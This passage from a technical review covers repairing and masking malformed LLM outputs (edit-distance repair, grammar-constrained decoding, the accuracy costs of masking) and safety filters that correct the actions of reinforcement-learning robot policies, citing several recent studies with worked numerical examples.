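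Cai and colleagues use a combined measure that also requires the correct chirality and double-bond arrangement. Boltz-2 with steering met all the conditions for 36.5% of the ligands in their test. Their own repair method, which rejects any correction that disturbs the rest of the structure too much, raised this to 45.2%.

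## Fixing syntax errors in generated text and code

Software can check the form of generated text or code much more easily than its meaning. An output can therefore pass every check on its form and still be wrong, just as a predicted molecule can pass every chemical check and still be in the wrong place.

When a language model books a meeting or fills in a medical record, another program has to read its output. The usual format is JSON, which stores data as named fields, as in `{"dose_mg": 1250}`. A *parser* reads the JSON according to a fixed grammar and normally rejects the whole text if a single bracket is missing. Parsers for programming languages are just as strict. Many applications also have a *schema*, which lists the fields that the JSON must contain and the type of each one. An output can follow the grammar but break the schema, for example by giving the dose as a word, and an output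 that satisfies both can still contain the wrong dose.

Developers can repair a broken string after the model has written it, or block invalid tokens while the model is writing. The second approach, called masking, is construction rather than repair. FALCON uses masking with a grammar for tours and schedules.

### The nearest valid string

The usual repair distance for text is the *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, where each edit changes one symbol. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i symbols of string a and the first j symbols of string b, then

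D(i, j) = min{D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c},

where c is 0 if symbol i of a equals symbol j of b, and 1 if not. The three options are to delete a symbol, to insert one, and to keep or replace one. The calculation starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j.

Here is a constructed example. The correct output is `{"dose_mg": 1250}`, but the model reaches its length limit and the text stops after the 12. The table counts each character as a symbol:

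| String | Edits from the broken output | Valid JSON |
|---|---|---|
| `{"dose_mg": 12` | 0 | no |
| `{"dose_mg": 12}` | 1 | yes |
| `{"dose_mg": 1}` | 1 | yes |
| `{"dose_mg": 1250}` | 3 | yes |

Adding the missing bracket to the cut-off output gives a dose of 12 mg, about a hundredth of the correct dose. This repair is a projection, since no valid string is closer to the output. The parser accepts the result, and so does a schema that only requires a number. The missing bracket was the only sign of an error in the text, and the repair removed it. A schema with a minimum dose might catch the error, but it is safer to treat a cut-off output as a failure and run the model again.

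### Listing all the nearby repairs

Considine (2025), in *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection*, describes a method that considers many repairs of a broken program instead of just one:

1. Build an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string symbol by symbol, that accepts every string within d edits of the broken program.
2. Combine it with the grammar of the programming language, which leaves exactly the strings that are both nearby and valid.
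3. Draw strings from this set, starting with those that a fast statistical model of ordinary Python code rates as most probable.
4. Use a slower neural network to rank the top 512 again by comparing each one with the broken program.

For example, if brackets have to balance, three valid strings are within one edit of the broken string `())`: `()`, `(())` and `()()`. The number of candidates rises steeply with the edit limit d, so the method allows only one edit more than the minimum needed to reach a valid program.

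Considine tested it on Python errors from the programming forum Stack Overflow, where each broken snippet comes with a human fix. The full collection has about 20,000 pairs. Considine kept those with fewer than 80 tokens and at most three edits, and used 4,586 for training and 2,238 for testing. The table shows where the human fix appeared in the ranking:

| Position of the human fix | Errors | Share |
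|---|---|---|
| First | 659 | 29.4% |
| Second to tenth | 626 | 28.0% |
| Lower than tenth | 349 | 15.6% |
| Never drawn | 604 | 27.0% |

All the candidates were syntactically valid, but the first one matched the human fix less than a third of the time. That is still up to five times the rate of earlier repair tools. GPT-5.4 mini, with one attempt per error, was competitive on longer snippets that needed a single edit, but did much worse on those that needed several edits.

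People often make more edits than are needed to produce a valid program. Among the Stack Overflow errors of this size, 54% of human fixes used the minimum number of edits, 35% used one more and 11% used two more. A repair tool that always returned a nearest valid string would therefore miss at least 46% of the human fixes.

These figures don't measure whether the repaired program does what its author wanted. A different fix might work just as well as the human one. A match means only that the structure is right, because the method replaces all names, numbers and quoted text with placeholders before the repair. The numbers 12 and 1250 become the same symbol, so the wrong dose would count as a perfect match. The method also doesn't check types, and Considine says a compiler or type checker must filter the repairs before users see them.

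### Masking invalid tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each after it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *grammar-constrained decoding*, a checker finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid string. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and chooses a token. For instance, if the schema requires a number after `"dose_mg":`, the model can't start a word there.

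A simple checker has to test every token in the model's vocabulary at every step, and Llama 3 has 128,000 tokens. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does most of this testing in advance. For complex programming languages, it computes the masks that block invalid tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier tools. The model then writes almost as fast as it would without a mask.

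Masking guarantees a valid output only if the model finishes it. The cut-off dose could still occur, because `{"dose_mg": 12` is a valid beginning. Some valid beginnings can also go on forever. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) give the example of a whole number, which can always take another digit. Their checker includes the symbol that comes after the number, such as a closing bracket, so that the model can end it. Blank space can cause the same problem, because JSON allows any amount of it between elements and a model can keep producing it until it reaches its length limit.

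Raising the token limit doesn't necessarily help. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised it from 512 to 4,096 for several masking methods, but the share of outputs that satisfied the schema hardly changed. The methods could keep opening nested objects and lists, and nothing steered them towards closing the brackets. The paper's own method measures how far the text is from a valid ending and guides the model towards one.

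A mask can also enforce the wrong rules. Models often wrap JSON in Markdown code markers, which many users would accept, but *Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that a mask will block them unless the schema explicitly allows them. Other masks are too lenient. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests for both faults by checking whether a tool allows every valid example and blocks every invalid one. A search in *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas for which XGrammar, a widely used masking tool, accepted complete JSON that broke the original schema. One required an object with named fields, but XGrammar accepted the number 0.

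### How masking distorts the probabilities

Even a correct mask can change how often a model gives each valid answer. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that writes five binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows 17 of them: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Since these 17 are equally likely, each should have probability 1/17 once the invalid strings are removed.

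With masking, 00000 has a probability of 1/2. Both digits are allowed at the first step because each can begin a valid string, so the model chooses 0 half the time. The mask then blocks every 1, so the model has to write four more zeros. If the model starts with 1, the mask blocks nothing, and each of the 16 strings keeps its original probability of 1/32.

To get the right distribution, the program would have to multiply the probability of each token by the chance that the model, left unmasked, would go on to complete a valid string. After text x, the correct probability of token t is proportional to

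p(t | x) × P(valid | x, t).

| First digit | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Correct probability | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

Masking replaces the chance of a valid ending with 1 whenever such an ending exists, however unlikely. Calculating the true chance means adding up the probabilities of all the valid endings. This is easy with four binary digits left to write, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 there are about 10⁵¹ ways to continue a text by ten tokens. Rejection avoids the calculation because the valid strings it keeps have exactly the right probabilities. It needs about 1.9 draws (32/17) on average here, but far more when valid outputs are rare.

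Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model, SHIM, to estimate the chance of a valid ending. It learns from 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and uses information the parser has already computed. They measure the remaining distortion by the *KL divergence*, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), where p is the correct distribution over valid strings and q is the actual one, so it is zero when the two are the same. Masking in the 17-string example gives a divergence of 0.47 with natural logarithms.

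On 14 grammars for short logical formulas, the divergence averaged 0.165 with masking and 0.038 with a simple version of SHIM. The simple version was also slightly faster, taking 2.52 seconds per output compared with 2.97 for masking. ASAp, an earlier method that corrects the probabilities by repeated sampling, averaged 0.351 and took 16.62 seconds, though Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples per grammar. SHIM was less consistent on database queries, but they tried only four.

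A low divergence means that the outputs closely match the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid strings. If the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer than to the right one, removing the distortion won't correct that.

### Training a model to work with its grammar

Masking can also lead *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token, to produce valid but wrong text. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that would normally write "great" or "huge", but the grammar allows neither word. The model picks "real", the most probable word left, and continues with "disaster", although the grammar also allowed the correct "major success". Beam search reduces this risk by developing several partial outputs at once, but it takes more computation.

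GrammarRL uses reinforcement learning to adapt the model to its grammar in advance, without correct answers. For each training input, the model generates three outputs under the mask, and beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. The second score discourages vague outputs that would fit almost any input. Training makes an output more likely if it scores better than the others for the same input.

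Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. The table averages the three models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Greedy decoding | Beam search | GrammarRL with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language glosses | 52.7 | 56.2 | 67.0 |
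| Classifying abstracts | 43.5 | 45.1 | 48.2 |
| Finding names | 62.3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |

On average, GrammarRL scored 9.8 points higher than greedy decoding but only 3.6 points higher than beam search. On names it did worse than beam search, by 7.0 points for the largest model. These averages combine different measures, since the gloss score counts overlapping words and the other two count correct labels. Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

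The same mask applied before and after training, so the gain came from better content, not better syntax. However, the comparison doesn't show how much masking had reduced accuracy, because it doesn't include a model without a mask.

### Accuracy with and without a mask

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, makes that comparison. Three small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, answered 1,000 simple problems each, such as short sums and logic puzzles. In one condition the prompt only asked for JSON, and in the other a mask enforced a schema:

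| Result | Prompt only | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answer, whether or not the output was valid | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The mask cut the share of correct answers almost in half. The loss was small for software that can read only valid JSON, because many of the correct answers produced without the mask were in broken JSON. Without the mask, the parser rejected 38.5% of the outputs, and 19.5% of those it accepted were correct, or about 12% of all outputs. With the mask, the parser accepted every output, and 11.0% were correct. One of the three models, however, was more accurate with the mask.

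In another of Ray's tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without the mask, but the mask reduced the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes. Of the 104 wrong entries made with the mask, 102 had only the duration wrong. The mask therefore seems to have caused trouble with one field rather than a general loss of understanding, and another schema might have given a very different result.

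Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely and putting the answer into the required format afterwards. In the calendar test, this also gave 91.5%, but only because it reused the outputs from the unmasked run, which were already valid. The result doesn't show how well the approach works when the first output is broken.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested masking on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 14 tasks such as extracting data from a receipt. Without a mask, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs satisfied the schema, and with a mask, all of them did. The average content score also rose for four of the models, in one case from 0.771 to 0.986, while the fifth already had a perfect score.

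Much of the difference from Ray's result probably comes from the scoring. Two models wrote prices on the receipt as text instead of numbers, and Chavan gave these outputs a content score of 0. With the mask, the same models scored 1. Chavan's score is therefore closer to Ray's "valid and correct" than to the share of correct answers regardless of format. The prices also show that a mask can fix an answer when only its type is wrong.

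The mask couldn't supply missing content. When a task required a web search and an email, the smallest model output only the search, with or without a mask. The schema allowed outputs with only one action, so the mask had nothing to block. This task accounts for the entire gap between the model's score of 0.943 and 1. A different model output both actions and received full marks, although the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

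Larger models can have trouble with masks too. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), masking helped weaker models but reduced the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4, which has 405 billion parameters, from 92.5% to 35.0%. Its accuracy reached 100% after further rounds of repair.

These results don't support a general claim that masking makes answers better or worse. Accuracy has to be measured separately from validity, because in Ray's tests, sets of outputs that were all valid ranged from 11.0% to 91.5% correct. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is uncertain.

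## Safety filters that correct the actions of learned policies

People can check a roster or a predicted molecule before they use it, but a robot chooses a new action many times a second and carries each one out immediately. Any repair therefore has to happen after the robot chooses an action and before it moves.

A *policy* is a rule that takes in the robot's *state*, such as its position and speed, and proposes an action. *Reinforcement learning* trains the policy by trying out actions, giving a reward after each one, and gradually shifting the policy towards actions that bring the highest total reward, or *return*. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and changes it if it could lead to a broken constraint.

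The filter has to keep the robot in states from which it can always stay safe. Checking only one moment ahead can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. For example, a cart that moves towards a wall at 1 m/s and can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second needs half a metre to stop. If it is 0.3 m from the wall, no action can prevent the crash.

One way to do this is a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the robot may approach danger. For a robot that can change speed almost instantly, the function might cap the approach speed at twice the remaining distance per second, which allows 1.0 m/s at 50 cm from the wall and 0.2 m/s at 10 cm. A *predictive filter* instead searches for a plan that starts with the proposed action, or one close to it, and ends in a known safe state such as a standstill. If it finds none, the robot continues with the last plan the filter found.

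### Masking, replacement and projection

In a survey of filters with hard guarantees, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to change an action:

- *Masking* lets the policy choose only from the safe actions.
- *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a backup, such as stopping, or for a random safe action.
- *Projection* swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one.

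Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and let φ(s, a) be 1 if the filter can verify that the action is safe and 0 if not. The masked policy is

πₘ(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b | s),

where the sum runs over all actions b. This is the same rescaling that a grammar mask applies to tokens. If no action is safe, the sum is zero and the formula fails, so Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, add a default action for that case.

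Suppose a robot can choose between four speeds, and the limit is 1.0 m/s. The table shows how often it would drive at each speed:

| Filter | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.05 |
| Masking | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Replacement by stopping | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Replacement by a random safe speed | 27% | 27% | 47% | 0% | 0.60 |
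| Projection | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 0.85 |

Projection stays closest to what the policy proposed, but it needs a meaningful distance between actions, which may not exist between choices such as "open the door" and "call the lift". Replacement by stopping needs only one action known to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. All three prevented every violation, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

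Masking is harder when actions are continuous, because the filter can't list the allowed ones. Krasowski and colleagues instead rescale the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. If the robot can steer between −20° and 20° but only −10° to 10° is safe, a proposal of 8° becomes 4°. Because rescaling changes safe proposals too, it isn't a repair operator, unlike replacement and projection, which change only unsafe ones.

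All these methods depend on the check that decides whether an action is safe. Krasowski and colleagues allow it to reject some safe actions but never to accept an unsafe one, so the model it uses must cover everything relevant to safety in the real system. Shperberg and colleagues note that an inaccurate mask can also discard the best safe action.

### Why a policy may keep proposing unsafe actions

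Suppose the robot can now choose any speed, earns a reward equal to its actual speed, and has a filter that projects any proposed speed above 1.0 down to 1.0. Whether the policy proposes 1.2 or 1.4, the robot drives at 1.0 and earns 1.0. Because the reward is the same, training doesn't teach the policy to propose lower speeds, and the robot would drive at 1.2 or 1.4 if the filter were removed.

Training can even push the proposed speeds up. A policy usually varies its actions at random to discover better ones. If its proposals average 1.0, the speed limit, with a standard deviation of 0.2, half of them are below the limit, and the actual speed averages 0.92. If they average 1.4, about 98% break the limit, the filter cuts those to 1.0, and the actual speed averages 0.998. The policy therefore earns more reward by proposing speeds well above the limit.

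Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use the term *action aliasing* for cases where the filter turns several unsafe actions into the same safe one, so they all bring the same reward. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return from each action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. An accurate critic gives these unsafe actions the same estimate, so it provides no direction for adjusting the policy among them.

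This can reduce performance even with the filter in place. Suppose a sharp bend makes 0.8 the best speed. A policy that proposes 1.4, which the filter cuts to 1.0, gets no signal to slow down, so the robot keeps taking the bend at 1.0. Markgraf and colleagues show the same effect in a simplified drone example, where the proposals never reached the safe set and the projected actions weren't the best ones either. An inaccurate critic may work better, because its errors can create a slope for the policy to follow. Training through the projection doesn't restore the signal, because the projection can cancel the change that is needed, as in power dispatch.

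### Penalising corrections or recording the executed action

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. The penalty is often w(u − ũ)², where u is the proposed action, ũ is the executed action and w is a chosen weight. Suppose w = 1 and the filter reduces proposals of 1.2 and 1.4 to 1.0, which has a reward of 1.0 before the penalty. The rewards are then 1.0 − 0.04 = 0.96 and 1.0 − 0.16 = 0.84, so training now lowers the proposals.

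The weight matters because of the random variation. If the standard deviation stays at 0.2, these are the proposals that maximise the reward minus the penalty:

| Penalty weight | Average proposal | Average speed with the filter | Proposals above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keeps rising | approaches 1.00 | approaches 100% |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 6% |

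A small penalty leaves the policy dependent on the filter, but a large one makes the robot slower than necessary. A policy without random variation could avoid this trade-off by proposing exactly 1.0, so the robot loses less speed if the variation fades during training.

Another remedy is to record the executed action for learning instead of the proposed one. The training data then correctly pair a speed of 1.0 with a reward of 1.0. This is sound for *off-policy* algorithms, such as SAC and deep Q-learning, because they can learn from actions of any origin. It is unsound for *on-policy* algorithms, such as the widely used PPO, which learn only from actions chosen by the current policy. They make an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out, using the probability with which the policy chose it. That probability is wrong if the filter substituted the action.

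The penalty works with both types, as long as the data contain the proposed action. With a mask over a fixed list of actions, the policy's choice and the executed action are the same, so the question doesn't arise.

Recording only the executed action has a drawback too, because the critic gets no training data for 1.2 or 1.4 and must extrapolate their values. In the speed example, the reward rises steadily up to 1.0, so the critic may estimate a still higher value for 1.4. Krasowski and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by having the algorithm learn from both the executed action and the penalised proposal.

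*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same executed action, by blending the policy's proposal u with a known safe action u_safe. The executed action is (1 − λ)u + λu_safe, where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. If the safe speed is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, proposals of 1.2 and 1.4 become 0.9 and 1.0, so the policy can still learn from the difference. However, the blend also lowers a harmless proposal of 0.8 to 0.7, and the method needs a reliable safe controller from the start.

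### Training a drone together with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested what happens when a policy trains with the filter it will later use. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, earning up to 1 point for each of 250 steps depending on how close it stayed to the path. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following the path perfectly would break the limits. The filter predicted 20 steps ahead.

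Some policies were trained without the filter, with or without a penalty for breaking a constraint. The others were trained with the filter, a penalty on corrections, and starting positions that the filter had verified as safe. All were trained with PPO in five runs each and tested from 100 starting positions.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it | Training steps that broke a constraint |
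|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Training with the filter raised the return by up to 7% compared with no filter and no penalty, but by less than 2% compared with the best penalty for violations. The second gain is small compared with the standard deviation of the results, which was about 14. The filter more clearly improved safety during training, which matters if a real drone does the learning. The few remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the constraints slightly so that the filter could always find a solution.

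The drone also flew more smoothly. A policy trained without the filter can repeatedly choose actions that would break a limit, and the filter's repeated corrections then make the controls oscillate. Training with the filter and a correction weight of 1 more than halved the rate at which the control inputs changed, but each training step took about five times as long.

The third column shows how much some policies depended on the filter. The two policies that scored highest with the filter, those with weights of 0.1 and 1, could hardly fly the path without it. For the policy with a weight of 10, removing the filter left the average return the same but raised its standard deviation from 14 to 50, so some flights must have gone badly wrong. All the policies broke constraints without the filter. The policies trained without it scored higher when it was off, since they could leave the permitted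 area to follow the path.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that this dependence isn't a problem if the filter also runs during deployment, which they assume. The assumption is reasonable for a drone that always carries its filter, but the dependence becomes a problem if someone transfers the policy to another machine or the filter's computer fails. A dependent policy is most dangerous when the filter is still running but no longer protects the robot. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that a filter keeps acting outside the conditions its designers planned for, even though its safety guarantees no longer hold there.

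Developers can detect a policy's dependence on the filter before that happens. The filter has both the proposed and the executed action at every step, so it can log how often it changes the action and by how much. Testing the policy in simulation with the filter switched off would also reveal the dependence. A table with only the filtered returns would have made the two most dependent policies look best.

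Each policy flew a real drone five times, with the filter on in every flight. The average return was 263.5 for the policy trained without a filter or penalty, 311.7 for the one trained with a penalty for violations, and 316.1 for the one trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1. The maximum was 375. Most of the improvement therefore came from discouraging unsafe actions in some way during training.

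### A proof that filtering need not reduce performance

Many researchers have assumed that a filter holds a policy back. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. Let V* be the highest return that any policy can achieve without ever breaking the constraint. The core of the argument is short:

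1. Whatever the policy proposes, the filter allows only safe actions, so the return with the filter can't exceed V*.
2. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions. The filter leaves these unchanged, so this policy earns V* with the filter too.

The best possible return in filtered training is therefore V*. If training finds a policy whose return is within ε of V*, that policy, run with the filter, is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

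The result depends on the filter blocking every action that could lead to a violation, now or later, and leaving every other action unchanged. Training must also start in a safe state, and the robot must use the same filter after training. The filter and the environment must not change over time.

The theorem allows an optimal policy to depend on the filter. In the speed example, a policy that always proposes 1.4 is optimal because the filter turns each proposal into 1.0. The theorem shows only that an algorithm that would converge without a filter also converges with one. It doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find the best policy, so a policy can still get stuck through aliasing.

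In practice, the hardest requirement to meet is that the filter restrict the policy as little as possible. If a robot's reward were proportional to its speed and the filter capped that speed at 0.8 when 1.0 is safe, the robot would lose 20% of its reward however long it trained. Verified filters tend to be too strict because they reject any action they can't prove safe.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, which had to reach a goal between pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action if the car could stop safely. It prevented every violation in five training runs per task. The other filter, which used a neural network to judge whether the car was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two methods that had no filter. With either filter, the final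 return matched or exceeded the return without one. A valid filter is unusually easy to build for this car because the car remains safe while stopped, whereas a drone can't safely stop its motors in flight.

Later work builds on the same idea. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter during and after training, and the policies learn to avoid corrections because corrections interfere with the task. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through a filter, with no safety term in the reward. Its filter keeps learning alongside the policy, so the proof's assumption that the filter is fixed doesn't hold during training.

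The form of the correction matters more if the policy was trained without a filter. A policy that learned from human demonstrations may fail if a correction moves the robot somewhere the demonstrations didn't cover. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) therefore slows the robot near people but keeps it on its planned path. Real robots completed about 80% of their tasks with or without this filter. In simulation, the success rate was 51% higher with this filter than with a control barrier function.

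### What happens when the filter misjudges positions

A filter needs information about where things are. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) measured how precise that information must be, using simulated robot arms that handle household objects. The policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An attempt counted as unsafe if the arm moved an object unrelated to the task by more than 5 mm, pressed with more than 200 newtons, hit itself or tilted a carried object too far.

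The policy proposes half a second of movement at a time. The filter runs this proposal in an exact copy of the simulator and allows it if no violations occur. Otherwise, it samples 15 more proposals from the policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also tries lifting the arm. The filter may still have to pick an unsafe action, so it isn't strictly a repair operator.

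With this exact knowledge, the filter raised the share of safe attempts by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. The 30.8-point gain is the least typical because it comes mostly from one task, placing a mug in a coffee machine, at which the policy rarely succeeded anyway.

The filter had little effect on task success. The largest drop was from 88.0% to 83.0%, for the policy π0.5 on the LIBERO-10 benchmark, and the other changes were within three points. In that test, the share of attempts that were safe rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, and the share that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%. The filter changed 4.9% of the policy's decisions.

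Choosing among the policy's own proposals had a limited effect. When the first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe about 43% of the time. For π0.5, a simpler filter that went straight to lifting the arm came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full filter's safety rate on two benchmarks. On LIBERO-10, however, it reduced task success by 7.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the full filter.

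Bolla then added random errors to the object positions that the filter received. With a median error of 3.18 mm, the filter lost 70% of its safety gain on the benchmark LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10, though the LIBERO-10 figure is uncertain. The filter could still detect dangerous proposals, but it became much worse at finding safe alternatives. In saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, an error of 2.35 mm reduced the share of correct choices from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% for picking at random.

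Another part of the loss occurs because the filter stops checking some constraints. If the error makes an object appear to have already moved more than 5 mm, the filter treats that constraint as broken and can't report a new violation. With a system that estimated positions from camera images, the filter wrongly treated at least one constraint as already broken in a quarter of decisions. A log of the filter's corrections would show nothing unusual at those moments.

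The typical error of such a system is a poor predictor of how well the filter will work. The camera system had a median error of only 0.56 mm for objects unrelated to the task, but one in ten of its errors exceeded 3.4 mm, and it was less accurate for the objects the robot had to handle. The filter improved safety by 6.5 points less with the camera system than with random errors of about the same median.

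Bolla trained several networks to predict violations in place of the simulator. They detected dangerous situations well but did barely better than chance at ranking the 16 proposals within one situation. The exact filter is too slow for a real robot. It took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first proposal was unsafe, while the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

Sensor noise also made an action mask less effective on a robot guide dog. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, used laser distance measurements to block steps that could make the robot or its user hit something. In simulation with ideal sensors, adding the mask after training raised the share of walks without a collision from 32% to 92%. With noisy sensors, the share rose only from 52% to 72%.

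Training with the full mask failed completely with both types of sensor. Making unsafe steps less likely during training, without ruling them out, worked better. With noisy sensors, halving the probability of unsafe steps gave the best result, 84% of walks without a collision. Cutting it to a tenth gave 68%, which was worse than adding the mask only after training. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests that each test had only 25 walks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.
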